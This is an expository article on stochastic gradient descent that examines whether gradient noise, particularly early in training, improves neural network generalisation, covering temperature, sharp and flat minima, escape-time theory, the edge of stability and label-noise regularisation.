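# Whether gradient noise early in neural network training improves generalisation

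## What gradient noise is and what is claimed for it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's answers on a set of examples come close to the right ones. At each step, the training program works out which small change to the weights would improve the answers. It normally uses a small random sample of the examples, because using all of them every time would take too much computation. Sampling introduces random error into the calculated change, and researchers call this error gradient noise. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have held that a network trained with this noise does better on new data than one trained without it. A narrower version of the claim, whose best-known form comes from a 2020 paper, is that most of the benefit arises early in training.

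The question matters to engineers as well as theorists. Engineers can finish training sooner by using a larger sample at each step and spreading the work over more machines. But if the noise in small samples improves the network, larger samples would lose some of that improvement.

### Training by gradient steps

Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. For a network that sorts pictures into classes, the loss on one picture is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares training to finding a low point on a landscape in total darkness by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and stopping it. The learning rate, η, sets how far the ball rolls each time.

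If C(w) is the average loss over all N training examples at weights w, one step of full-batch gradient descent is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇C(wₜ).

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, replaces the full gradient ∇C with an average over a random batch of B examples:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ, where gₜ = (1/B) Σ ∇Lᵢ(wₜ), summed over the examples i in the batch.

Lᵢ is the loss on example i. Each step uses a new batch, and training usually goes through the whole training set before reusing any example. One such pass is an epoch. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so an epoch at batch size 128 takes about 390 steps.

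A network can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it generalises. Researchers therefore measure generalisation on a test set that is not used in the gradient steps. They report either the loss on that set or the test accuracy, which is the share of its examples that the network gets right. These two measures do not always move together. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to read handwritten digits. Its test loss rose late in training while its test accuracy stayed level, because the network's outputs kept growing more extreme. "Generalisation gap" usually means the difference between training and test performance, but in work on batch size it often means the difference in test accuracy between a small-batch run and a large-batch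 run.

### Noise, batch size and temperature

Gradient noise is the difference gₜ − ∇C(wₜ). It averages to zero over all the batches the program could have drawn, and its size depends on the batch size B. In a toy case with one weight and four training examples, whose gradients are 1, 3, −2 and 2, the full gradient is their mean, 1. The gradient from a batch of one example differs from it by 0, 2, −3 or 1, so the mean squared error is 3.5. Averaging two independent draws would halve that to 1.75. Averaging two different examples, as is done in practice, reduces it further, to 1.17, and a batch of all four has no error.

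Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a noise covariance that amounts to (1/B − 1/N)·F, where B is the batch size, N is the number of training examples and F is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. With 50,000 examples and a batch of 128, the 1/N term is negligible, so the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. Increasing the batch from 128 to 1,024 divides the variance by about eight and the standard deviation by about 2.8.

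The effect of gradient noise on the weights also depends on the learning rate η, which multiplies both the gradient and the noise. Over k steps during which the gradient hardly changes, the useful part of the movement adds up to kη∇C. The noise adds k independent random displacements, each with variance η²F/B, so their total variance is kη²F/B = (kη) × (η/B) × F. For a given amount of progress kη, the variance therefore grows in proportion to η/B. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call this ratio the temperature, by analogy with the random motion of particles in a warm fluid.

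A learning rate of 0.1 at batch size 128 gives a temperature of 0.1/128, or about 0.00078. To match it at batch size 1,024, the learning rate has to rise eightfold, to 0.8. This also keeps progress per epoch the same, since 390 steps of 0.1 and 49 steps of 0.8 both total about 39. Someone who raises the batch size to 1,024 but leaves the learning rate at 0.1 cuts both the temperature and the progress per epoch to an eighth, and cannot tell which change hurt the network.

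Temperature reduces gradient noise to one number, but the noise is stronger along directions in weight space where the gradients of individual examples differ more, and its pattern changes as the weights move. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, therefore count the covariance of the gradients as a separate factor alongside learning rate and batch size. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, tie the interpretation of η/B as a temperature to special cases, such as noise of roughly equal strength in every direction. According to *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), the structure of the noise can also bias training towards flatter directions. Two runs at the same temperature are thus comparable when they share a network and a dataset, but temperature means much less across different networks.

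Most practical training adds momentum, which updates the weights with a decaying sum of past gradients:

vₜ₊₁ = m vₜ + gₜ, wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η vₜ₊₁.

If the gradient stayed constant at g, the sum would settle at g(1 + m + m² + …) = g/(1 − m). The effective learning rate is therefore η/(1 − m), and the temperature is η/((1 − m)B). With the usual m = 0.9, a nominal learning rate of 0.1 acts like 1.0, and the temperature at batch size 128 is 0.0078, ten times the value without momentum. Training with momentum behaves much like training without it at the effective learning rate when learning rates are small, but not when they are large. Some software uses a running average instead, with (1 − m)gₜ in place of gₜ, which removes the factor of ten. In *On the Performance Analysis of Momentum Method*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) found gaps in test accuracy between the two conventions when they kept the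 other settings the same. Momentum also acts as a filter that smooths the sequence of gradients.

### Sharp and flat minima

Suppose the loss, plotted against a single weight, has two valleys with equally low floors, one wide (flat) and one narrow (sharp). Near the bottom of each, the loss rises above its minimum by about ½hw², where w is the distance from the lowest point and h is the curvature. If h is 1 in the flat valley and 100 in the sharp one, moving the weight 0.1 from the lowest point raises the loss by 0.005 in the flat valley and by 0.5 in the sharp one. This suggests why flatness might help generalisation. The loss on new data is a slightly different curve from the training loss, and if its valleys sit a little to one side, a network at the bottom of the sharp training valley will have a much higher loss on new data than one at the bottom of the flat valley.

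A real network has millions of weights, so the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, replaces h. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The usual measures of sharpness are the largest eigenvalue and the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. To avoid the computation needed to find eigenvalues, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) used the highest loss found within a small box around the solution. Even the sharp solutions in that paper were steep in only a small share of directions, about 5% in one example.

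Curvature also limits the learning rate. In the one-weight valley, a gradient step turns w into (1 − ηh)w, so the distance from the bottom shrinks only if η is below 2/h. At η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by 0.9 in the wide valley and by −9 in the narrow one, so the weight leaves the narrow valley. A large learning rate can therefore rule out sharp valleys even in full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise. The same limit restricts how far temperatures can be matched across batch sizes. If the largest eigenvalue is 5, learning rates above 0.4 are unstable, so training with a batch larger than 512 cannot reach a temperature of 0.00078. Larger batches then have to run at lower temperatures, which is why Smith and colleagues look for the effect of noise by comparing small batches with very large ones.

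A well-known defect of sharpness as a measure is that it can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, a network with two weights that outputs a·b·x, and should output x, computes the same function with a = 1, b = 1 as with a = 10, b = 0.1. With the loss ½(ab − 1)², the largest Hessian eigenvalue at these settings is a² + b², which is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection for deep networks in 2017, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) treats it as a serious reason to doubt that flatness alone predicts generalisation.

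### How the idea developed

Bottou (1991), in *Stochastic Gradient Learning in Neural Networks*, described the stochastic method as faster than full-gradient descent and "less prone to reach bad local minima". He compared it to simulated annealing, a search method modelled on cooling metal that makes large random moves at first and smaller ones later, and he described the learning rate as controlling a temperature. His argument was about minimising the training loss and did not address the difference between training and test performance.

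Smith and colleagues trace the belief that noisy training generalises better to a 1993 chapter by Heskes and Kappen and to *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998). By 2012 the observation was familiar enough that *Decoupling the Data Geometry from the Parameter Geometry for Stochastic Gradients* (Schaul, Zhang and LeCun, 2012) mentioned it in passing, with the qualifier "sometimes".

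The idea about flatness developed separately. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber were the first to search for flat minima deliberately, in 1994. They altered the training method rather than relying on batch noise. They reasoned partly that the weights at a flat minimum need only a few digits each, and that simpler descriptions of data tend to generalise.

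In 2016, Keskar and colleagues reported that large batches end in sharper minima with lower test accuracy, and proposed that noise pushes the weights out of narrow valleys. Smith and Le remarked a year later that the 2016 experiments had found the influence of noise strongest at the start of training. Smith and colleagues made this point central in 2020, writing that "the benefits of noise primarily arise early in training". Li and colleagues extended the claim to the fast-changing part of the gradient in 2024. In the account of Yang and colleagues, noise moves the network between valleys towards flatter ones during an early exploratory phase, and stronger noise makes that phase last longer. Test accuracy varied only weakly across their settings, so their evidence is much stronger on flatness than on generalisation.

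### Four claims

The popular statement that early gradient noise helps networks generalise contains up to four separate claims.

1. Gradient noise improves test performance.
2. The benefit comes from noise early in training.
3. The noise works by steering the weights into flatter regions.
4. The part of the gradient that changes quickly from step to step carries the benefit.

Noise could improve generalisation for reasons other than flatness, and it could help equally at any point in training. A result that supports one claim about noise may therefore not support the others.

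A fall in test accuracy at large batch sizes does not show that noise improves test performance. Over a fixed number of epochs, a run at batch size 1,024 takes an eighth as many steps as one at 128 and may have trained too little. Good evidence would give each batch size its own best learning rate and the same number of steps, and would show the large-batch run doing as well on the training loss but worse on the test set. Smith and colleagues report such cases. It would count heavily against the claim if full-batch gradient descent, with no other help, equalled well-tuned SGD on the test set. A match that depends on an added penalty is harder to interpret. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which full-batch descent equalled SGD once the loss included a penalty on the size of batch gradients. Noise was not necessary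 there, but the penalty may have had the same effect.

Testing whether the benefit comes early requires experiments that change the noise during only one phase of training. The benefit is early if small batches followed by large ones do as well as small batches throughout, while the reverse order does worse. If late noise recovers the whole benefit, it is not early. Changing the batch size is a cleaner test than changing the learning rate, which alters the length of the steps as well as the noise. The 2020 statement is based largely on experiments with learning rates, which found that, at a fixed batch size, the starting rate that gave the best test accuracy hardly fell as training grew longer. That pattern fits an early benefit from either noise or long steps. Definitions of "early" also differ. Smith and colleagues hold the starting rate for the first half of all epochs, whereas Yang and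 colleagues end the early phase at the point after which switching off the noise always leads to much the same solution.

The flatness claim is causal, so a correlation between flat minima and good test accuracy is not enough to support it. Noise has to produce flatter solutions, flatness has to improve test performance, and the advantage of noisy training should shrink when a noise-free method reaches equally flat regions. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization* (2026), an optimiser built to seek flat regions produced very flat networks that had still only memorised small arithmetic tasks. This shows that flatness does not guarantee generalisation, though flatter networks could still tend to generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports sharp minima that generalise better than the flattest ones, but also that gradient descent is unlikely to find them and that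 flat minima generalise better than most sharp ones. Because the flatness claim is about where SGD ends up, the finding that gradient descent is unlikely to reach these sharp minima matters more than their existence.

The claim about fast changes treats the gradient of each weight as a signal over time, with a slow part that persists over many steps and a fast, high-frequency part that does not. If the claim holds, smoothing away the fast part early in training should lower test accuracy at an equal effective learning rate, and smoothing it away late should not. If the same smoothing lowered accuracy equally in full-batch training, sampling noise would not be responsible, because the fast part of the gradient and the noise are different things. For example, in a valley with curvature 15 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by −0.5, so the gradient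 flips sign every step even without sampling. Noise that is independent from one step to the next also has slow components as strong as its fast ones, so removing the fast part leaves some of the noise. Li and colleagues varied momentum in ordinary SGD and interpreted their results as matching the 2020 view of early noise, but that inference holds only to the extent that the fast part of the gradient and the noise are the same.

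## Theory: how noise could steer training towards flat regions

Gradient noise averages to zero, so it is not obvious why it should favour flat regions over sharp ones. The usual explanation is that the noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves more steeply. It therefore disturbs the weights more in sharp regions than in flat ones, and theorists have worked out several ways this could move the weights towards flatter ones.

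### Why the noise grows with curvature

A model with one weight shows why gradient noise is linked to curvature. Suppose the model predicts wxᵢ for example i, the right answer is yᵢ, and the loss is ½(wxᵢ − yᵢ)². The curvature h of the average loss is the mean of xᵢ². The gradient on one example is xᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the prediction error, and near the minimum these gradients average to zero. If the errors are unrelated to the inputs, the variance of the gradients is sh, where s is the mean squared error. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides this variance by B, so the noise variance is sh/B, which is proportional to both the curvature and the model's remaining error on its training examples.

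Now let u be the distance from the bottom of a valley with loss ½hu². Each SGD step multiplies u by 1 − ηh and adds a random displacement with variance η²sh/B. The variance V of u stops changing when

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²sh/B, which gives V = ηs / (B(2 − ηh)).

The average loss above the valley floor is ½hV, or

excess loss = ηsh / (2B(2 − ηh)).

With η = 0.1, B = 100 and s = 1, this is about 0.00056 for h = 2 and 0.005 for h = 10, so it is nine times as large in the sharp valley. If the noise were equally strong in both valleys, the ratio would be only 1.8. Doubling the batch size halves both values.

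### Escape over a barrier

Weights that keep bouncing will eventually bounce over the wall of their valley. To estimate how long that takes, theorists usually replace the separate steps of SGD with a continuous random motion, written as a stochastic differential equation:

dw = −∇C(w) dt + √(ηΣ(w)) dWₜ.

Here Σ is the covariance of the gradient noise, Wₜ is Brownian motion (a model of a randomly jostled particle), and each training step advances the time t by η. If Σ equals the Hessian divided by B, the strength of the random term depends on the temperature, η/B.

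In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated the average time a jostled particle needs to cross a barrier. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, adapted the calculation to noise proportional to the Hessian. Their escape time is

τ = (2π/|h_b|) · exp[ (2BΔL/η) · (p/h_a + (1 − p)/|h_b|) ],

where ΔL is the height of the barrier, h_a is the curvature at the bottom of the valley along the escape route, h_b is the (negative) curvature at the top of the barrier, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route.

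For a barrier of height 0.01 with h_b = −2 and p = ½, and still with η = 0.1 and B = 100, the formula gives about 12,700 steps to leave a valley of curvature 10 and about 690,000 to leave one of curvature 2. On CIFAR-10 those are roughly 25 and 1,400 epochs, so an ordinary training run would probably leave the sharp valley and stay in the flat one. At batch size 200, leaving the sharp valley takes about 5 million steps. Xie and colleagues argue that large-batch training ends in sharp minima mainly because the run finishes before it can escape them.

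The formula also implies that, given unlimited time, weaker noise would favour flat valleys more strongly. In the example, the weights stay in the flat valley 55 times as long as in the sharp one at batch size 100, and about 3,000 times as long at batch size 200, where the noise is weaker. On this theory, stronger noise does better in practice only because training is short.

The strong dependence on curvature arises because the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, Xie and colleagues find that curvature affects the escape rate only through a factor outside the exponential, so the preference for flat valleys is much weaker. They tested the predicted scaling by starting 100 runs per setting at a known minimum and counting the steps each took to reach the edge of the valley. They rescaled the weights to change the sharpness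 without changing the barrier. The escape rate followed the predicted exponential dependence on sharpness, batch size and learning rate. However, the systems were very small: a ten-dimensional test function, logistic regression, and networks of two or three layers trained on tabular data. The experiments confirm the formula in settings chosen to satisfy its assumptions, so they are weaker evidence about large networks.

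### How well the assumptions hold

A continuous motion approximates SGD well only if each step is small compared with the width of the valley. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) solved the discrete updates exactly in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, and the excess-loss formula above is the one-weight case of their result. The continuous approximation replaces 2 − ηh in that formula with 2. It gives an excess loss of 0.0005 for the flat valley, which is nearly right, and 0.0025 for the sharp one, which is half the true value. It also does not show that the excess loss grows without limit as ηh approaches 2. In simulations with 10,000 runs of a single weight, the continuous approximation was acceptable only while ηh was below 1.

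Liu and colleagues also corrected the escape formula for finite steps. In the two-valley example, the correction cuts the time to escape the sharp valley by about half and the flat one by about 40%, so escape is faster than the continuous theory predicts, but the preference for flat valleys hardly changes.

**Gaussian noise.** The equation treats the noise as Gaussian, meaning that very large deviations are extremely rare. Simsekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that the noise is heavy-tailed, with frequent large jumps, which would change how the weights cross barriers. Xie and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the 2019 measurements, which pooled the gradient values of all the weights as if every weight had the same noise distribution. When Xie and colleagues instead compared the noise across many random batches, it looked Gaussian, both in a small network on handwritten digits and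 in a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) on CIFAR-10. They claim this only for batch sizes above 16.

**Noise proportional to the Hessian.** For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual justification is a theorem that the covariance of single-example gradients equals the Hessian when the network's probabilities match the true ones. Xie and colleagues measured a correlation of up to 0.999 between the two in trained networks, but a correlation that high still leaves room for a curved relationship. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, found one. They begin with an objection about units: multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 but the noise covariance by 100, so the two cannot be strictly proportional. (In the one-weight model, the factor s takes up the difference.)

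Their derivation uses the fact that, within one layer, replacing a training example with a similar one of the same class has the same effect as a small change in the weights. The difference between the gradients of two batches then depends on the Hessians of single examples. The noise covariance is therefore proportional to the average of the squared single-example Hessians, which gives extra weight to the examples with the highest curvature. The full Hessian is the average of the same Hessians without squaring.

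Zhang and colleagues then compared the noise with the curvature along the 1,000 steepest directions of individual layers. The noise variance was proportional to a power of the curvature, and they proved that, if such a power law holds near a minimum, the power must lie between 1 and 2. The measured power was close to 1 for networks trained on squared error and about 1.4 for networks trained on cross-entropy, the negative log-probability loss used for most classifiers. With a power of 1.4, the excess loss in the example would be 17 times as large in the sharp valley as in the flat one, instead of nine times, which strengthens the escape argument. But the power differs between layers, and the network as a whole need not follow a single power law.

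The worked example holds the error s fixed, although s shrinks as the network fits its training data. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) accounts for this by using the ratio of the loss at the top of the barrier to the loss at the bottom, instead of the difference. Sharp minima are still easier to leave, but a valley whose floor is close to zero loss becomes very hard to leave by this route because the ratio is very large. Kramers's method also assumes that the weights settle into a valley long before they leave it, which describes early training poorly because the loss is then falling fast. *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021) derives exponentially efficient escape without that assumption. Yang and colleagues observed hopping between valleys early in training, which is more direct evidence about that phase.

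### The stability limit, with and without noise

The rule that full-batch gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η matters in practice because training typically reaches that limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which kept rising until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or slightly above that value. The loss fluctuated from step to step but still fell over longer stretches. They called the rise progressive sharpening and the hovering state the edge of stability.

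When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped near the new limit, so the step size had been holding it down. Their run on a VGG network, another standard image classifier, shows how large this effect can be. With steps small enough that the sharpness never reached the limit, it rose from about 6 to a peak of 2,228. Training that way by gradient descent would have taken more than 16,000 steps, while training with a step size of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, took 329.

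Sharpness does not always rise during training. Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wider networks and on easier tasks, and with cross-entropy loss the sharpness usually fell at the end of training. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpening occurs only if the sharpness at which training would stabilise is above the initial sharpness. Cohen and colleagues explicitly do not claim any connection between sharpness and generalisation.

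These results make it hard to attribute flatness to noise. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 at a fixed batch size doubles the temperature but also lowers the stability limit from 20 to 10, so either change could explain a flatter network. Holding η/B constant doesn't solve this, because a larger batch then requires a larger learning rate, which lowers the limit. Changing only the batch size at a fixed learning rate separates the two effects.

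Sampling noise can make training unstable in a valley where full-batch descent is stable. Suppose a valley has average curvature 16 and the learning rate is 0.1, so full-batch descent is stable up to a curvature of 20. Half the training examples have curvature 32 and half have zero curvature, and all have their minimum at the same point. Full-batch descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by −0.6 at each step and converges. With a batch of one, each step multiplies the distance by either −2.2 or 1, so the weight never gets closer to the bottom. The average squared distance grows by a factor of 2.92 per step, or about 45,000 in ten steps. With a batch of 16 drawn independently, it shrinks by a factor of 0.52 per step.

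This kind of escape does not require a lucky sequence of pushes over a barrier. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) reports experiments in which full-batch gradient descent nearly converged before training switched to SGD at the same learning rate. The minimum was stable without noise, so only the noise could drive the weights out, and in every model examined they reached a region of high loss within ten steps. According to the paper's analysis, the escape time depends only on the logarithm of the barrier height. The direction of escape may also matter. *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that when SGD leaves a sharp minimum, a substantial component of its loss lies along flat directions. Full-batch descent lacks this component when it leaves because its step size is too large.

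The curvature of the full training loss is an incomplete guide to stability in SGD because each step follows the loss of a different batch. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) adds that noise alone can make the loss bounce, so a bouncing loss is not by itself a sign that SGD is at the edge of stability. Andreyev and Beneventano introduced a better measure called Batch Sharpness, which is the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. In SGD, Batch Sharpness climbs to 2/η, while the ordinary sharpness stops lower.

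### How far noise lowers the sharpness at a fixed step size

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why it stops lower, and they ran the comparison with a fixed learning rate. Their explanation starts from an account of the noise-free case by Damian and colleagues. At the edge of stability the weights oscillate across the steepest direction. Let x be the size of that oscillation and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The curvature of a neural network's loss varies from place to place, and a wide oscillation pushes the weights towards places where it is lower. On average, one step changes y by

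η(α − ½βx²),

where α is the rate of progressive sharpening and β measures how strongly the oscillation pushes the sharpness down. The two forces balance when the average of x² is 2α/β. Without noise, the oscillation keeps that size when the sharpness is at 2/η.

Gradient noise enlarges the oscillation at every step. The balance still requires the same average x², so the oscillation must shrink a little by itself between the random pushes, and it does so only if the sharpness is below 2/η. Solving for the gap gives

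gap = ηβσ²/(4α),

where σ² is the variance of the noise along the steepest direction. That variance falls in proportion to 1/B, so the gap should as well, and it disappears in full-batch training.

The experiments used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a learning rate of 0.01, for which the sharpness limit is 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of about 208 with full-batch descent, 207 at batch size 1,000 and 191 at batch size 50. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, settled at about 202 with the full batch and 131 at batch size 50. In the fully connected network, the gap shrank with batch size B as B to the power −1.27, while the formula predicts −1. The gap's predicted absolute size depends heavily on how α is measured, so the predicted scaling is better supported.

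Since the step size was the same throughout, the reduction in sharpness, 8% in one network and 35% in the other, came from the batch size. The contribution of the noise looks modest compared with the VGG run, in which the step size made the difference between 2,228 and a limit of 12.5. However, these were different networks, and training on the full dataset could change the proportions.

### Noise as a penalty added to the loss

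The escape and stability arguments treat noise as something that throws the weights out of a valley. A different line of theory asks which loss the noisy algorithm is in effect minimising. For small learning rates, SGD follows a path close to smooth descent on a modified loss, which Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, write as

C(w) + (η/4) · average of ‖g‖²,

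where g is the gradient on a random batch and the average runs over batches.

The factor η/4 corrects for taking finite steps. In the valley ½hu² with h = 2 and η = 0.1, one gradient step multiplies u by 0.8. Smooth descent over the same time multiplies it by e^−0.2, or 0.819. Adding (η/4)(hu)² to the loss raises the effective curvature from 2 to 2.2, and smooth descent then multiplies u by e^−0.22, or 0.803, which is much closer to the gradient step's 0.8.

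The average of ‖g‖² is the squared length of the full gradient plus the total variance of the noise. The first term is zero at any minimum, so it cannot favour one minimum over another, and it is the only term in full-batch descent. The variance term does not vanish at a minimum and is proportional to 1/B. In the one-weight model it adds ηsh/(4B) to the loss, which is 0.0005 for h = 2 and 0.0025 for h = 10, the same excess losses that the continuous approximation gave. Both calculations give the average increase in loss caused by the bouncing, and the penalty turns that increase into a gradient that the weights can follow without having to jump between valleys.

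This sliding requires many connected solutions with different curvatures, which large networks usually have. It also requires noise at those solutions, but ordinary batch noise vanishes when a network fits every training example perfectly (s = 0).

### The proof for noisy labels

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, got round the vanishing noise by adding noise of their own. At each step their algorithm changes the correct answer for every example in the batch by +σ or −σ at random before computing the gradient. They proved that the weights then come close to a stationary point, a place where the slope is zero, of

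C(w) + λR(w), with λ = ησ²/B and R(w) = −(1/(2η)) · Σ ln(1 − ηhᵢ/2),

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For small η, R is a quarter of the trace. For larger η it penalises the largest eigenvalues disproportionately, and it becomes infinite when one of them reaches 2/η. At η = 0.1, a single curvature of 2 gives R ≈ 0.53, one of 10 gives 3.5, and one of 19 gives 15.

Two weights are enough to show the core of the proof. Let the loss be ½h(v)u², a valley whose floor runs along v and whose curvature h(v) changes along the way. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, where u = 0, so gradient descent does not move along it. Label noise keeps u fluctuating around zero with mean square V. The slope of the loss in the v direction then averages ½h′(v)V, so gradient steps move v towards lower curvature, where the valley is wider. The theorem extends this to many weights. Its proof splits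 the path of SGD into smooth descent on the penalised loss, random fluctuations around that path and a small remainder, and shows that the remainder stays small for long enough for the analysis to start again from a new reference point.

Damian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay, two common aids to generalisation. They started from two solutions with 100% training accuracy. One, found by full-batch gradient descent, had a test accuracy of 76%. The other, made deliberately bad by first training on random labels, had 48%. They then continued training with SGD at batch size 256, flipping labels at random with probability 0.2. The trace of the Hessian fell and test accuracy rose. The run from the first solution reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD, and the run from the second came within one percentage point of it. Whether the fall in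 the trace caused the gain depends on how well flatness predicts test performance.

The theorem is the firmest result in this area, but it is narrower than the popular claim. It covers weights that start near a solution with almost zero training loss, so it describes a slow drift late in training. The proof assumes that label noise is injected with the same strength everywhere and dominates the batch noise. For arbitrary noise, Damian and colleagues could prove the result only near a single point, because the penalty changes as the weights move. They construct an example in which ordinary mini-batch SGD cycles forever, so it cannot be minimising any fixed penalty.

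### When less noise means a sharper solution

The modified loss penalises the variance of the gradient, and the argument that this leads to flat regions relies on variance and curvature rising together. Xu and colleagues studied a model in which the two need not always rise together, a deep linear network (a chain of matrices multiplied together) that learns a linear rule from examples with errors in the labels. As with the weights a and b in a·b·x, one matrix can grow while the next shrinks, so some of the network's perfect solutions are arbitrarily sharp. Xu and colleagues worked out exactly which solution minimises gradient variance and how sharp it is, as measured by the trace. Its sharpness does not depend on where training starts.

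SGD with label noise ends at the flattest solution only if the noise is equally strong in all outputs. An example is a two-layer network that should learn to copy its two inputs to its two outputs. The size of a first-layer weight affects how much label noise from both outputs reaches the gradients, while the size of a second-layer weight affects only the noise from its own output. If output 1 has clean labels and output 2 has noisy ones, a large second-layer weight on output 1 adds little gradient variance, so SGD can use it to keep the corresponding first-layer weight small. But the large weight still counts fully towards the sharpness. By the formula of Xu and colleagues, the flattest solution has a trace of 8, and SGD finds it when the noise is equal. If the standard deviations of the label noise are 1 and 10, SGD ends at a trace of about 18.7, and if they are 1 and 100, at about 146.

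This does not contradict the label noise theorem of Damian and colleagues, which they state for a single output, so the noise cannot differ between outputs. Their image experiment is also consistent with this, since random flips among the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 should spread the noise fairly evenly across the outputs.

Xu and colleagues also tested the idea beyond linear networks, on fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers. In all of them, the final solution became sharper as the label noise became more unequal, up to a plateau that they attribute to limited training time. In the linear network, they also switched from SGD to full-batch descent partway through training, and the sharpening stopped. This shows that the sharpening had a different cause from progressive sharpening, which also occurs without sampling noise. They conjecture that language data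 naturally have unequal noise, because a word such as "the" is often easy to predict, whereas nouns and verbs are not.

Their result applies only to small learning rates, because the modified loss assumes that training is stable. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot account for the edge of stability and that large learning rates might suppress the sharpening. Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent reaches the edge of stability on standard image networks at any practical learning rate. Liao and colleagues found that smaller batches led to flatter solutions in that regime. Both findings may hold, but in different regimes. Noise may lower sharpness while the step size is near its stability limit, then reduce gradient variance once the learning rate is small, whatever that does to sharpness. Nobody has yet solved a model that covers both regimes.

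## Theory: why the early phase could matter most

The arguments so far explain why noise could favour flat regions, but not why it should matter more at the start of training than later. The label noise theorem of Damian and colleagues even describes a slow drift after the network has fitted its data. Early noise can matter most only if it has an effect that later training cannot undo. Theorists have proposed that it determines the order in which the network learns patterns, or that it leads the weights into a valley they can no longer leave once the noise falls.

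### The order in which a network learns patterns

Image classifiers are usually trained with a large learning rate that is then cut in steps. A run that uses a small rate from the start is ahead at first, on both training and test images, and falls behind only after the other run's first cut. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, explain this by the order in which the network learns patterns rather than by flatness.

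They construct data with two kinds of pattern, and each example carries one or both. The first is a noisy cloud of points in d dimensions that a plane divides into two classes. Finding the plane takes many examples because there are so many dimensions. The second is clean and consists of three nearly identical directions, with the middle one in one class and the outer two in the other. No plane can separate the middle direction from both outer ones, so the network needs non-linear neurons, but the pattern varies so little that the network can memorise it from a few examples.

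Suppose a fifth of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, a fifth only the clean one, and the rest both. With a small learning rate, the network quickly fits the clean pattern wherever it occurs. The loss and gradients on those examples are then close to zero, so the network can learn the noisy pattern from only the remaining fifth of the data. With a large learning rate, the network cannot fit the clean pattern at first, so it learns the noisy one from all 80% of the examples that contain it. It then learns the clean pattern after the learning rate is reduced.

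The proof concerns a two-layer network of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron that is on for all three clean directions, or off for all three, is linear across them, and no sum of linear functions can separate the middle direction from the other two. The network therefore needs neurons that switch on somewhere between the directions. Noise in the weights keeps shifting every neuron's switching point, and the directions are so close together that the network cannot keep the switching points between them. The network can still learn the noisy pattern because it can express a separating plane with whichever neurons happen to be on. After the cut, the noise is too weak to move many switching points, so the network memorises the clean pattern and keeps the plane.

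Suppose the training set contains d/κ² examples, where d is the number of dimensions and κ is small, and about d/2 of them carry only the noisy pattern. If p is the share of such examples, the small-rate run has a test error of at least a constant times p, while the run that starts with a large rate has at most a constant times pκ, up to a logarithm. With d = 1,000 and κ = 0.1, about 500 of the 100,000 examples carry only the noisy pattern, too few to locate the plane in 1,000 dimensions.

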